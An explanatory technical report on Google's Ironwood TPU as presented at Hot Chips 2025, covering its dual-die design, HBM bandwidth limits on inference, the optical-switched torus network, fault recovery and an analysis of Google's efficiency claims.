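# Google's Hot Chips 2025 presentation on the Ironwood TPU (TPU v7)

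## What Google presented, and the Ironwood chip with its memory

Ironwood is the seventh generation of the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, a line of chips that Google designs to train and run AI models. Two Google engineers, Norman Jouppi and Sridhar Lakshmanamurthy, described it on August 26, 2025 at Hot Chips, an annual conference where chip designers present new processors. Jouppi was the lead author of Google's 2017 paper on the first TPU. The trade site ServeTheHome says in its on-site report, *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), that their talk was the last of the conference.

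Google had already published the main figures in April 2025. Its launch post, *Ironwood* (2025), listed a peak of 4,614 teraFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second), 192 GB of memory and 7.37 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each chip, with systems of up to 9,216 chips. Google did not then describe the inside of the package, so outsiders worked from photographs. In *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025), The Next Platform zoomed in on one and counted two compute chiplets and eight banks of memory, which it guessed to be 24 GB each.

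The slides, *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), confirmed that reading. Most of what the talk added was about the system's design rather than its speed. The slides included a block diagram of the chip and explained how optical switches join the racks, how the hardware detects its own faults, and how Google smooths out sudden swings in power use.

Google was already installing Ironwood in its own data centers by August, and the presenters promised that cloud customers would get it soon. On November 6, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025), in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*, wrote that the chip would be generally available "in the coming weeks" and that the AI company Anthropic planned to use up to a million TPUs. On November 25, Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, wrote on Google's blog that the chip was available to cloud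 customers. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*, however, list a preview on November 24, 2025, and general availability on March 31, 2026, almost five months after the November 6 announcement.

### The TPU line

Google started the first TPU project in late 2013. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, explained the reasoning two months before Hot Chips. An ordinary processor multiplying matrices uses most of its energy for control logic and for fetching numbers from registers and memory, and very little for the arithmetic. A chip built around matrix multiplication can fetch each number once and use it many times. The first TPU could only run trained models, but the second, in 2017, could also train them.

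In June 2026 the two presenters, with Cliff Young and David Patterson, published a retrospective, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). It reports that TPU v2's block diagram still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Google mostly added more units and made them bigger. Peak speed per chip in BF16, a 16-bit number format, rose from 46 teraFLOPS in TPU v2 to 2,307 in Ironwood.

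Google compares Ironwood with two predecessors, and the size of any improvement depends on which one is the baseline. TPU v5p (2023) was Google's previous large training chip. Trillium (2024) was the generation just before Ironwood. Jouppi and colleagues describe Trillium as focused on inference, the running of trained models, and leave it out of their table of training machines. Google launched Ironwood as the first TPU designed specifically for inference, but the Hot Chips slides present it for both training and serving, and the 2026 paper counts it among the training chips.

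### Two dies, two TensorCores

Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies, which are separate pieces of processor silicon in one package. According to ServeTheHome, Google said in the talk that it no longer wanted the chip's size to be capped by the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Google Cloud calls the chip TPU7x, and its customer documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, adds that using two dies makes manufacturing cheaper. Each die has one TensorCore, two SparseCores and half the memory, and a direct link joins the two dies at six times the speed of a single link to a neighboring chip. Smaller dies in the package handle the signals that leave it. Google used AI methods to design some of the arithmetic circuits and to arrange the floor plan.

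The TensorCore does the bulk of a model's arithmetic, with three kinds of unit:

- The scalar unit fetches instructions and controls the rest. Each instruction is a very wide bundle that holds commands for all the units at once, and the compiler decides in advance what runs together.
- The vector unit applies operations element by element, such as activation functions and normalization.
- Two matrix units multiply matrices. They account for nearly all of the peak figure.

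Each die also has a 64 MiB scratchpad called the vector memory. Software explicitly moves data into it from main memory, whereas a conventional processor would rely on a cache.

A matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply and add. It multiplies an input vector *x* by a table of weights *w*, so the *j*-th output is the sum over *i* of *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. The hardware first loads each weight *w*ᵢⱼ into the cell in row *i* and column *j*. The input *x*ᵢ then enters at the edge of row *i* and moves one cell along the row at every clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. The *j*-th output leaves at the bottom of column *j*. More input vectors follow close behind, so once the grid is full, every cell works on every tick.

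The chip multiplies matrices in a grid of 256 by 256 cells without sending intermediate results back to memory. Each input is fetched once and used in 256 multiplications, which Jouppi said cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. However, the grid's fixed size wastes capacity when a model uses smaller blocks. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Llama 3 8B, an open model whose attention layers use blocks 128 numbers wide. The compiler has to fill the other half of the grid's width with zeros, so these multiplications can reach at most 50% of the grid's peak speed, or 25% for a model with blocks of 64.

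### FP8 and the peak figures

Ironwood's peak of 4,614 teraFLOPS is for FP8, an 8-bit format, and its BF16 peak is half that. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the range, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP8 has two versions, one with three fraction bits and one with two. Shorter fractions need much smaller multiplier circuits, and each FP8 number needs half the wiring and storage of a BF16 number, so the same area of silicon can complete more multiplications per clock cycle. Earlier TPUs had no FP8 circuits and emulated the format, which is why v5p's listed peak is 459 teraFLOPS in both formats.

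One slide puts Ironwood at more than ten times the compute of v5p. The gain is fivefold when both chips are measured in BF16, and the other factor of two comes from moving to FP8. But v5p also had a fast 8-bit mode. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a technical primer, lists it at 918 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, and Ironwood's FP8 peak is about five times that.

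In practice, FP8 less than doubles training performance. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations* puts the possible improvement over BF16 at 1.3 times. Part of any training step is not matrix multiplication, and converting numbers to eight bits without losing accuracy requires extra work to rescale them.

Jouppi and colleagues list four matrix units of 256 by 256 for BF16, which act as four units of 512 by 512 for FP8. Those sizes cannot produce both peak speeds at one clock speed, because the larger grid has four times as many cells but the FP8 peak is only double the BF16 peak. Google's documentation doesn't give a clock speed that would settle the question. In *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?*, an April 2025 post on xpu.pub, a processor analyst derived one, but the calculation works only if Ironwood has eight matrix units, the same number as v5p.

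### SparseCores

Google built the SparseCore to look up embeddings, a task poorly suited to grids of multipliers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one item, such as a video or an advertisement. Recommendation systems keep huge tables of embeddings, and every request reads a few rows scattered across the table. Each SparseCore has 16 small tiles that can keep many memory requests in flight at once. SparseCores typically account for about 5% of a TPU's die area and power.

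Recommendation models made up 61% of the work on Google's TPUs in 2016 and about a quarter in 2022. As their share fell, Google also gave the SparseCores the job of running collectives, the operations in which many chips exchange or add up their results. The matrix units would sit idle while the TensorCores handled these operations.

*Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, by Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues, reports how much time the handover to the SparseCore saved on 64 Ironwood chips. The time per training step fell by 22% for a model of under 20 billion parameters with short inputs, by 15% for a 110-billion-parameter model, and by only 5% when the inputs were very long. These results come from Google engineers tuning Google's own chip, but Ibarra and colleagues describe the same pattern in inference. They also note that for small exchanges the overhead of involving the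 SparseCore outweighs the benefit, so the software now keeps those on the TensorCore.

Sources number the same Ironwood SparseCore differently. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy call it the fourth generation, while SemiAnalysis and The Next Platform call it the third. The Next Platform counts from v5p, with Trillium second. Google evidently starts earlier. In its slides, it claims 2.4 times the speed of the third generation, and the 2026 paper gives the same figure for the step from v5p to Ironwood, which would make v5p's SparseCore the third.

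### Memory

Ironwood keeps models and working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. The package has eight stacks of HBM3E, each with eight dies and 24 GiB of capacity, for a total of 192 GiB. Google gives the bandwidth as 7.3, 7.37, 7.38 and 7.4 terabytes per second, but these figures differ by little more than 1%, which doesn't affect anything below. A full system has a shared pool of 1.77 petabytes of this memory.

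Each of Ironwood's HBM3E stacks has half the maximum capacity and, at a little over 900 gigabytes per second, roughly three quarters of the maximum bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives those maximums as 48 GiB and 1,254 gigabytes per second per stack.

The first four rows of this table come from Google Cloud. The last two follow from them by division.

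| | TPU v5p | Trillium | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 (teraFLOPS) | 459 | 918 | 2,307 |
| Peak FP8 (teraFLOPS) | 459 | 918 | 4,614 |
| HBM capacity (GiB) | 95 | 32 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,765 | 1,638 | 7,380 |
| BF16 operations per byte read, at peak | 166 | 560 | 313 |
| Time to read the whole memory (ms) | 37 | 21 | 28 |

Ironwood has six times the memory capacity of Trillium and 4.5 times the bandwidth, but only 2.5 times the BF16 speed. Compared with v5p, the previous training chip, it has 2.7 times the bandwidth and five times the BF16 speed, so it has less bandwidth for each operation. Both comparisons are fair, and Google's launch post used Trillium as the baseline for memory.

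Bandwidth matters so much because of how language models generate text. A model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces its answer one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time (decode). In prefill, the chip reads a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored record of the conversation (the KV cache) again at every step, and it does very little arithmetic with each byte. Ma and Patterson conclude that decode is inherently limited by memory.

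Two calculations show what this means for Ironwood. The first concerns a single user. 192 GiB is about 206 billion bytes, and at 7.3 trillion bytes per second one full read takes

206 × 10⁹ ÷ 7.3 × 10¹² ≈ 0.028 seconds.

If a model and its cache filled the memory and every step had to read all of it, each step would take at least 28 milliseconds. That would limit ordinary generation to about 35 tokens per second for each user, however fast the matrix units are. How To Scale Your Model does the same calculation for an older TPU and notes that real systems come close to the bound when they serve few users at once. A system can exceed 35 tokens per second by spreading the model over more chips so that each reads less, storing the weights in fewer bits, or having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large one check them all in one pass.

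The second calculation concerns the chip as a whole. To reach its FP8 peak, Ironwood must perform

4,614 × 10¹² ÷ 7.3 × 10¹² ≈ 630 operations

for every byte it reads from HBM. Engineers at Meta arrive at almost the same number: Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs*, compute 625 for FP8 and 313 for BF16, using the slightly higher bandwidth figure. An FP8 weight is one byte, and one token needs one multiplication and one addition with it, two operations in all. So the chip has to process around 315 tokens together before arithmetic becomes the limit. With one user in decode, the matrix units would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

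BF16 has the same threshold, since each weight takes two bytes instead of one and the peak compute rate is half as high. FP8 therefore speeds up decode mainly by halving the data read for the weights, while its doubled peak contributes almost nothing. For a model of 100 billion parameters, each step takes about 27 milliseconds in BF16 and 14 in FP8.

Batching 315 users is hard. Each user has a separate KV cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache data read per user. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Liu and colleagues give an example with 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, so a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert only 256 tokens on average.

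Sources differ on whether Ironwood's two cores share its 192 GiB of HBM. Jouppi and colleagues write that a TPU's two cores share their HBM and that the compiler can present them to the programmer as one large core, called Megacore. Ibarra and colleagues report in SemiAnalysis that Ironwood departs from this arrangement and appears to software as two devices. Google Cloud's customer documentation supports their account. It describes two chiplets with 96 GB each and separate memory spaces, calls this a departure from Megacore, and likens the programming model to that of TPU v3. Liu and colleagues, who program the chip from outside Google, describe it the same way. The sentence from Jouppi and colleagues is best read as a statement about the TPU family that is accurate for v4 and v5p but misleading for Ironwood.

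The difference matters to programmers because a model larger than 96 GB has to be split even on a single chip, and the split works best when the heaviest traffic stays on the fast link between the two dies. Jajoo and colleagues gained 4% in long-input training by dividing the work this way. Liu and colleagues had the two dies of each chip share the work of every active expert during decode, which cut the running time of that part by up to 21%.

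## How 9,216 chips are joined and kept running

Google calls the full 9,216-chip Ironwood system a superpod. It fills 144 racks, and a network called the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI) links the chips directly to one another. Every chip contains a router that passes data to the next chip, so the network needs no separate packet switches.

### From tray to cube

The smallest unit is a tray of four chips, with a host computer that supplies their input data. Sixteen trays and their hosts fill a rack. The rack's 64 chips are wired as a 4 × 4 × 4 block, which Google calls a cube. Each chip has six links, two along each dimension.

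The 64 chips in a cube have six links each, which gives 384 link ends. A line of four chips has three links between neighbors, and the cube has 16 such lines in each of three dimensions, so it has 3 × 16 × 3 = 144 internal links. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a Hot Chips tutorial from two days before the talk, lists 64 of these as traces on the trays' circuit boards and 80 as copper cables. The internal links use 288 of the link ends. The remaining 96 ends, 16 on each face of the cube, connect to optical fibers that leave the rack.

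Google first used this design in TPU v4. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) report in *TPU v4* that an optical link costs more than ten times as much as an electrical one, which is a reason to use copper for as many links as possible. A block of 64 chips fits into one rack with its hosts, while a block of 8 × 8 × 8 chips would have needed several racks. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the same construction in systems from TPU v4 to TPU 8t, which belongs to the generation after Ironwood.

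### The torus and its optical switches

Google connects the last chip in every line back to the first, turning the line into a ring. Data then needs fewer hops to get from one side of the machine to the other than it would if the links stopped at the outer faces. Each chip belongs to three rings, one along each dimension of the grid, in an arrangement called a 3D torus.

Rings suit the collective operations that large models depend on. For example, if every chip in a ring of *n* needs a copy of the data that all the others hold, each chip first sends its own block to the neighbor on its right. At each later step, it forwards the block it just received from the left. After *n* − 1 steps every chip has all the data, and chips have sent data only to their immediate neighbors.

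The rings close through optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to reflect light from one fiber into another without reading the data or converting it to electrical signals. Once the mirrors are in position, the two fibers behave like a single cable until software moves the mirrors again, which takes milliseconds. Optical parts called circulators let light travel both ways in the same fiber, which halves the number of ports and cables.

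Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) explain in *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis, which fiber goes to which switch. Each dimension of a cube has a "plus" face and a "minus" face, with 16 link positions on each. For each position, the fibers from the plus faces of all 144 cubes run to one side of a single switch, and the matching fibers from the minus faces run to the other side. The switch's mirrors can connect any fiber on one side with any fiber on the other, so the plus face of any cube can join the minus face of any cube, including its own. Two plus faces can't be joined, but a torus doesn't require such links.

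Google calls the set of chips assigned to one job a slice. For a slice of one rack, the switches connect each face of the cube to the opposite face, which makes rings of four chips. For a slice of 4 × 4 × 8 chips, the switches for the third dimension connect the plus face of cube A to the minus face of cube B, and the plus face of B back to the minus face of A, so the rings in that dimension have eight chips. The two racks can be anywhere in the superpod, and nobody has to move a cable.

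With 16 positions per face and three dimensions, the superpod needs 48 switches. Patel and his co-authors reach the same number by counting fibers:

144 cubes × 96 fibers ÷ 288 ports per switch = 48.

Each switch takes two fibers from every cube, for a total of 288. TPU v4 also had 48 switches, but each took only 128 fibers because there were 64 cubes. Google has not published the port count of Ironwood's switches, but this wiring requires at least 288 ports, plus any spares for testing and repairs. The TPU v4 switches had eight spares.

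Software can also shift the connections so that a ring returns to a different cube from the one where it started. This "twisted" torus shortens the longest routes in slices that are not perfect cubes. On TPU v4, twisting raised the throughput of all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip, by 63% on 128 chips and 31% on 256. Patel and his co-authors report that Ironwood clusters also support twisting.

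### What the links can carry

Each ICI link carries 100 GB/s in each direction, so a chip with six links can send 600 GB/s and receive 600 GB/s at the same time. The 1,200 GB/s in Google's specifications is the sum of both directions. Liu and colleagues caution that a chip isn't guaranteed that bandwidth to any single destination.

Ironwood has the same link speeds as TPU v5p, but its BF16 peak is five times as high. Makhija's slides list gains of 1.5 to 10 times in computing speed, memory bandwidth and ICI bandwidth. There is no ICI gain over v5p, but a factor of 1.5 fits a comparison with Trillium, which has 800 GB/s. The imbalance between computing speed and link speed affects how programmers divide up a model. Google Cloud warns in its tuning guide that a chip has to perform about 11,500 operations for each byte it sends, which matches the BF16 peak divided by the 200 GB/s available along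 one dimension. Splitting individual weight matrices across chips can easily leave the matrix units idle while data crosses the network.

For the whole superpod, Jouppi and colleagues list a bisection bandwidth of 76,800 GB/s in their 2026 paper. This is the most data per second that can cross from one half of the machine to the other in one direction, at the weakest place to cut it. They don't give the dimensions of the torus, but the figure points to 16 × 24 × 24 chips, or 4 × 6 × 6 cubes. A cut across one of the long dimensions goes through 16 × 24 = 384 rings and severs each ring in two places:

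384 × 2 × 100 GB/s = 76,800 GB/s.

Any other way of stacking 144 cubes into a solid block gives a lower bandwidth. The same method reproduces the published 25,600 GB/s for TPU v4, which had 16 × 16 × 16 chips and 50 GB/s links.

That total is large, but the 4,608 chips in each half share it. If every chip sent equal amounts of data to every other chip, half of all traffic would have to cross the middle, and no chip could send more than about 33 GB/s, though its links can carry 600 GB/s. In a slice of 8 × 8 × 8 chips, the limit is 100 GB/s. The full torus therefore works well for ring collectives, in which data moves between neighbors, but is much less suited to all-to-all exchanges, which mixture-of-experts models need for sending tokens to their experts.

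### 1.77 petabytes of shared memory

Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy described the superpod's combined HBM as 1.77 petabytes of "directly addressable" shared memory, a record for a shared-memory multiprocessor. This means a program on one chip can specify a location in another chip's memory, and the hardware will deliver data there without involving the host computers' processors.

The same slides describe the memory as non-coherent. In a coherent system, hardware prevents a processor from using an old copy of a value after another processor has changed it. On Ironwood, software has to do this. A program must wait for a signal that a transfer is complete before it accesses the data, and a mistake can corrupt results without warning.

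Ironwood chips may also be able to write to each other's memory but not read from it. Jouppi and his co-authors write that TPU v2 had this restriction, which kept the design simple, but they don't discuss whether later chips dropped it. *Distributed Computing in Pallas for TPUs*, a tutorial for JAX, Google's main TPU programming framework, describes the restriction as a property of TPUs in general, though its sample output comes from TPU v4. JAX's documented command for remote copies only sends data from the current device to another. The best evidence for Ironwood itself is JAX's *SparseCore Kernel Writing*, a guide with examples run on the chip. It applies the standard rules to remote copies from SparseCores and describes no remote read.

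The restriction therefore very likely still holds for anyone who programs Ironwood through JAX. The hardware could have a read function that Google doesn't expose, since the slides mention millions of outstanding memory references between chips for the SparseCores, and some of those could be reads. In practice, when a chip needs data held on another chip, the other chip has to send it. Memory is shared more loosely than in an ordinary multiprocessor server, where any core can read any address.

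Remote memory is also far slower than local memory. A chip reads its own HBM at 7,300 GB/s, about 12 times the 600 GB/s that its six links can deliver together and 73 times the 100 GB/s of a single link. Reading a full 192 GiB takes 28 milliseconds locally and at least a third of a second over the network. Programmers still have to place data close to the chips that use it.

The 9,216 chips have 1.90 petabytes of memory in total, since each has 192 GiB. The 1.77 petabyte figure comes from using 192 GB per chip, but 192 GiB is 7% more. A single job can use only the memory in its own slice. The largest of the common slice shapes that Google Cloud lists has 2,048 chips and 0.42 petabytes, although slices can in principle grow to 9,216 chips.

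### Keeping a job alive

In large training runs the chips work in lockstep, so one failed machine stops the whole job. The weakest part is usually the host computer. A superpod has 2,304 hosts, and if each is up 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are up together only

0.999²³⁰⁴ ≈ 10% of the time.

At 99% per host, the chance is below one in ten billion. A machine with fixed wiring would hardly ever be complete.

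The optical switches let Google replace a broken cube with a healthy one. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure on TPU v4. A program on each host monitors the chips and links and alerts the cluster's scheduler when it finds a serious fault. The scheduler marks the machine as unavailable and signals the job to save its state if it still can. It then picks a new set of cubes, and the switches move their mirrors to connect them. Each machine runs a short test workload, and training resumes from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The job loses whatever it computed after that checkpoint. ServeTheHome's account of the talk describes the same approach for Ironwood, with frequent checkpoints.

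On an average day, 0.08% of the machines (a host and its four chips) in a TPU v4 supercomputer failed. At that rate, an Ironwood superpod would lose about two machines a day. The switches failed half as often, but a broken switch does more damage because every cube has fibers connected to it. Swapping cubes doesn't help, so Google's software routes data around the missing links with an extra hop in another dimension. This slowed nine typical workloads by 0.5% to 8.6%. Zu and colleagues report that TPU v4 had a system availability of 99.98% with these measures.

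Replacement requires spare cubes, which is why Google chose 9,216 chips, or 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips, a popular size, use 128 cubes and leave 16 spare. A superpod of 8,192 chips would have left none. TPU v4 had this problem, as its 4,096 chips could not reliably run two 2,048-chip jobs because a single fault would leave one job short of chips.

Jouppi and colleagues argued in 2026 that the alternative, putting spare chips in every rack, would also require switches in the rack and could take up nearly half its space, but they gave no detailed comparison. The optical approach appears to add little to cost or power. On TPU v4, the switches, fibers and optical modules made up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

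### How much of a superpod is available

In May 2026 Google published a model of how many cubes a customer can expect to work at the same time. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, treat each of the 144 cubes as independently healthy with probability *p*. The chance that at least *k* are healthy is then the binomial sum

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(144, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹⁴⁴⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 144.

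They conclude that 130 cubes, or 8,320 chips, are available 95% of the time, and recommend 125 cubes for jobs that need 99%. They don't publish *p*, but the 130-cube figure implies that it is about 93.5%. The table shows the results derived from that value.

| Cubes needed | Chips | Time available if *p* = 93.5% | Google's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 128 | 8,192 | 98.7% | – |
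| 130 | 8,320 | 95% | 95% |
| 135 | 8,640 | 54% | – |
| 144 | 9,216 | 0.006% | – |

Google's second figure does not follow from the first. With the same *p*, 127 cubes would be available 99% of the time and 125 cubes 99.9% of the time. For 125 to be the limit at 99%, *p* would have to be about 92%, and 130 cubes would then be available only a little over 80% of the time. Google may have added a safety margin. The difference may also arise because real failures are not independent. A power or cooling fault can take out several racks at once, which makes large outages more common than the formula predicts.

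A *p* of 93.5% means that about nine cubes are unavailable for large jobs at any moment. A single failed chip or link is enough to disqualify a cube, so most of the chips in these cubes still work, and customers can use them for smaller jobs. The model also supports Google's choice of 16 spare cubes, because all four 2,048-chip jobs could then run 98.7% of the time.

But a job that needs all 9,216 chips could run for less than three minutes a month. The superpod's figures of 42.5 exaFLOPS and 1.77 petabytes of memory cover all the installed hardware, but the largest job that can run dependably gets about 90% of it. Patel and his co-authors expect full-size slices to be rare. In a one-day sample of TPU v4 use from November 2022, each slice size above 3,072 of the 4,096 chips made up less than 0.1% of use.

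Besides availability, customers care about goodput, the share of normal training throughput that remains as useful progress after failures and recovery. Google has reported goodput of 97% for its Gemini 1.0 model on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several 8,960-chip TPU v5p pods in different data centers. It has not published a figure for Ironwood.

### Wrong answers without an error message

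All of this assumes that faults are noticed. Some defective chips keep running and occasionally produce a wrong number, a problem known as silent data corruption. Jouppi said in June 2025 that an outright failure is preferable, because operators then know to go back to a checkpoint. In training, chips constantly add up one another's results, so a wrong value on one chip can spread to all of them, and later checkpoints will contain the damage. Running every calculation twice would catch most such errors but roughly double the computation.

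Ironwood adds two hardware checks to the software checks that earlier TPUs relied on. The first is a self-test engine inside the matrix unit, which runs known calculations and looks for wrong results. Google uses it in manufacturing, again at installation, and later during operation to find chips that have developed a defect.

The second check tests the vector unit while it does real work. Ironwood's wide instruction bundles often have empty slots, and the hardware uses them to repeat vector operations picked at random. It repeats the work of odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones, so a faulty lane isn't used to check its own result. The check doesn't change the program's results, and Jouppi and colleagues report no loss of speed and a negligible effect on power.

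The replay checks only a sample of calculations, so it is good at finding a chip that makes repeated mistakes but will usually miss a one-off error. The matrix units do most of the arithmetic, but the 2026 paper describes no comparable check on their live calculations. A defect in a matrix unit that appears only with certain data or at certain voltages could go undetected until a self-test happens to trigger it.

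Ironwood's matrix unit also has a redundant row of cells. Jouppi and colleagues compare it to the spare rows in memory chips, which let a manufacturer sell a chip despite a small defect. The redundant row mainly raises the number of usable chips per wafer. Google has not indicated that it can switch in the row after a chip has entered service.

According to the 2026 paper, the replay unit has consistently found defective chips that every other test had missed, and Google uses the optical switches to take them out of production immediately. Google has not published how many faulty chips the checks find, what share of errors they catch, or how often they flag a healthy chip.

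## The performance-per-watt claims

At Hot Chips 2025, Google's Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy said Ironwood delivers twice the performance per watt of Trillium and called it "industry-leading". Their last slide included the line "Who wants nuclear reactors?" In 2026, Jouppi and colleagues reported that Ironwood was about six times as power-efficient as TPU v5p and about thirty times as power-efficient as TPU v2.

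The figures for Trillium and v2 date from Google's April 2025 launch post, which gives "2x" for Trillium in one place and "nearly 2x" in another. Data Center Dynamics reports that Amin Vahdat, who ran Google's machine learning systems and cloud group, told journalists "almost twice". The slides give no figure for any competing chip to support the "industry-leading" claim. In April 2025, xpu.pub gave Nvidia the lead in peak operations per watt because its Blackwell chips support the 4-bit FP4 format.

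### Peak speed divided by design power

All three numerical claims appear to rest on a chip's peak FLOPS divided by its thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that its cooling must be able to remove. Both are design figures, so calculating the ratio doesn't require running a program or measuring power. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it would be better to use performance and power measured on production work, as one of them, David Patterson, had recommended with two Google colleagues in 2024.

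*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of five earlier TPUs, found that TDP was two to six times the chips' average power draw. This ratio varies too much from chip to chip to cancel out in a comparison between generations.

Peak FLOPS is also a poor guide to how fast a chip generates text, because memory bandwidth is usually the limit. An Ironwood chip has 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of a v5p chip, but the 2026 paper's figures imply that it also has about 1.8 times the TDP, so its bandwidth per watt of TDP is only about 1.5 times as high.

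Ironwood's performance per watt is 29.3 times that of TPU v2. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* mistakenly gives this ratio as an efficiency of "29.3 teraflops per watt", which would mean the chip needs only 157 watts to reach its peak performance.

### The effect of number format

Because Ironwood's FP8 peak is double its BF16 peak, any comparison with an older TPU depends on which format Google uses for each chip.

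The footnotes to the charts in the April 2025 post explain part of this. The efficiency chart shows peak FP8 FLOPS per watt of TDP for each chip package. According to a note to a separate specifications table, v4 and v5p only emulated FP8, but neither note covers Trillium.

For v5p, the 2026 paper removes the doubt. Its table gives relative efficiencies of 5.2 for v5p and 29.3 for Ironwood, with TPU v2 set at 1. Dividing one by the other gives 5.6, which the paper rounds to six. But the table counts Ironwood at its FP8 peak and v5p at its BF16 rate. With BF16 on both sides, Ironwood's figure halves and the gain is

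29.3 ÷ 2 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 2.8.

Comparing Ironwood's FP8 peak with v5p's 8-bit integer peak gives the same answer. The thirtyfold gain over TPU v2 has the same problem and falls to about fifteenfold.

The Trillium claim is harder to check. ServeTheHome wrote from the conference that it was unclear whether the comparison used the same data type for both chips. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025), published on Google's blog in November, repeats the figure without naming a data type.

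Google hasn't published a TDP for Trillium, but its efficiency claim can be checked against other figures. Ironwood has 2.5 times Trillium's BF16 speed, so if Google compared both chips' BF16 performance, a twofold gain in performance per watt would mean that Ironwood's TDP is only about 1.25 times Trillium's. Since Ironwood's TDP is 1.8 times that of v5p, Trillium's would have to be about 40% higher than v5p's. That is hard to believe, because Patel and colleagues write that Trillium needs significantly less power than v5p, and Schneider and colleagues measured averages of 153 watts for a Trillium chip and 331 watts for a v5p chip.

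If Google counted Ironwood in FP8 and Trillium at its BF16 rate, as it did with v5p, Ironwood has five times Trillium's speed and 2.5 times its TDP. Trillium's TDP would then be about 30% below v5p's, which fits the other evidence much better. So the twofold gain very probably comes from the switch to FP8, with little or no improvement in peak BF16 operations per watt.

| Compared with | Google's figure | With BF16 on both sides |
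|---|---|---|
| Trillium | 2 | probably about 1 |
| TPU v5p | 5.6, rounded to 6 | 2.8 |
| TPU v2 | 29.3, rounded to 30 | about 15 |

FP8 does save energy for customers whose models tolerate it. But the FP8 figures apply only to work that actually runs in FP8.

### How much power a superpod uses

Google has not published Ironwood's power consumption per chip. The launch post does say that a 9,216-chip system spans "nearly 10 MW", which allows an estimate:

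10,000,000 watts ÷ 9,216 chips ≈ 1,085 watts per chip

4,614 teraFLOPS ÷ 1,085 watts ≈ 4.25 teraFLOPS per watt in FP8.

In BF16, the result is about 2.1 teraFLOPS per watt. The analyst at xpu.pub used the same method and got about one kilowatt per chip.

Google doesn't specify what the 10 megawatts include. A superpod also has host computers, and Makhija shows separate racks for the optical switches and for the pumps that circulate coolant. If the figure covers all this equipment, each chip uses noticeably less than 1,085 watts. Hosts alone can make a big difference, since parts other than the TPUs used about 39% of a v5p machine's power in Schneider and colleagues' measurements. Google also doesn't specify whether 10 megawatts is a design maximum or a typical load.

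### Measurements from Google's data centers

Better evidence comes from Google's own fleet. In *AI infrastructure efficiency*, Huang and Patterson (2026) used a method from Schneider and colleagues to report how much carbon dioxide Google's TPUs caused per operation in January 2026. Counters on the chips record the operations, and sensors in the power supplies record the electricity used by each machine (a host and its TPUs). Google then adds the electricity used to cool the data center.

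Deployed Ironwood chips performed five times as many BF16 operations per second as deployed v5p chips. That matches the fivefold rise in peak BF16 speed, so Ironwood seems to achieve about the same share of its peak as v5p. Operating emissions fell from 712 to 195 grams of CO2 equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations. These figures are location-based, meaning they use the average emissions of the local power grids and don't count Google's clean energy purchases.

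The drop in emissions is also a drop in energy use, because

emissions per operation = emissions per kilowatt-hour × kilowatt-hours per operation.

Huang and Patterson applied the same company-wide average for emissions per kilowatt-hour to every chip, so the ratio of two chips' emissions per operation is also the ratio of their energy use per operation. Emissions per operation were 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood, so v5p used about 3.7 times as much energy per operation as Ironwood.

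This result lies between the 2.8 for peak BF16 and the 5.6 that Google gets by mixing formats. One likely reason is that the study counts FP8 and BF16 operations equally, although FP8 operations take less energy. Another is that Ironwood's actual power use appears to have risen less than its TDP. Five times the operations at 3.7 times less energy each works out to about 1.4 times the power per chip, compared with 1.8 times the TDP.

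Ironwood's measured efficiency appears to be about an eighth of the peak calculated above. Google's location-based emissions averaged 366 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023. If the 2024 average used for the new figures was similar, Ironwood performed about 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 4.25 at peak. The measured figure includes hosts, cooling and idle time.

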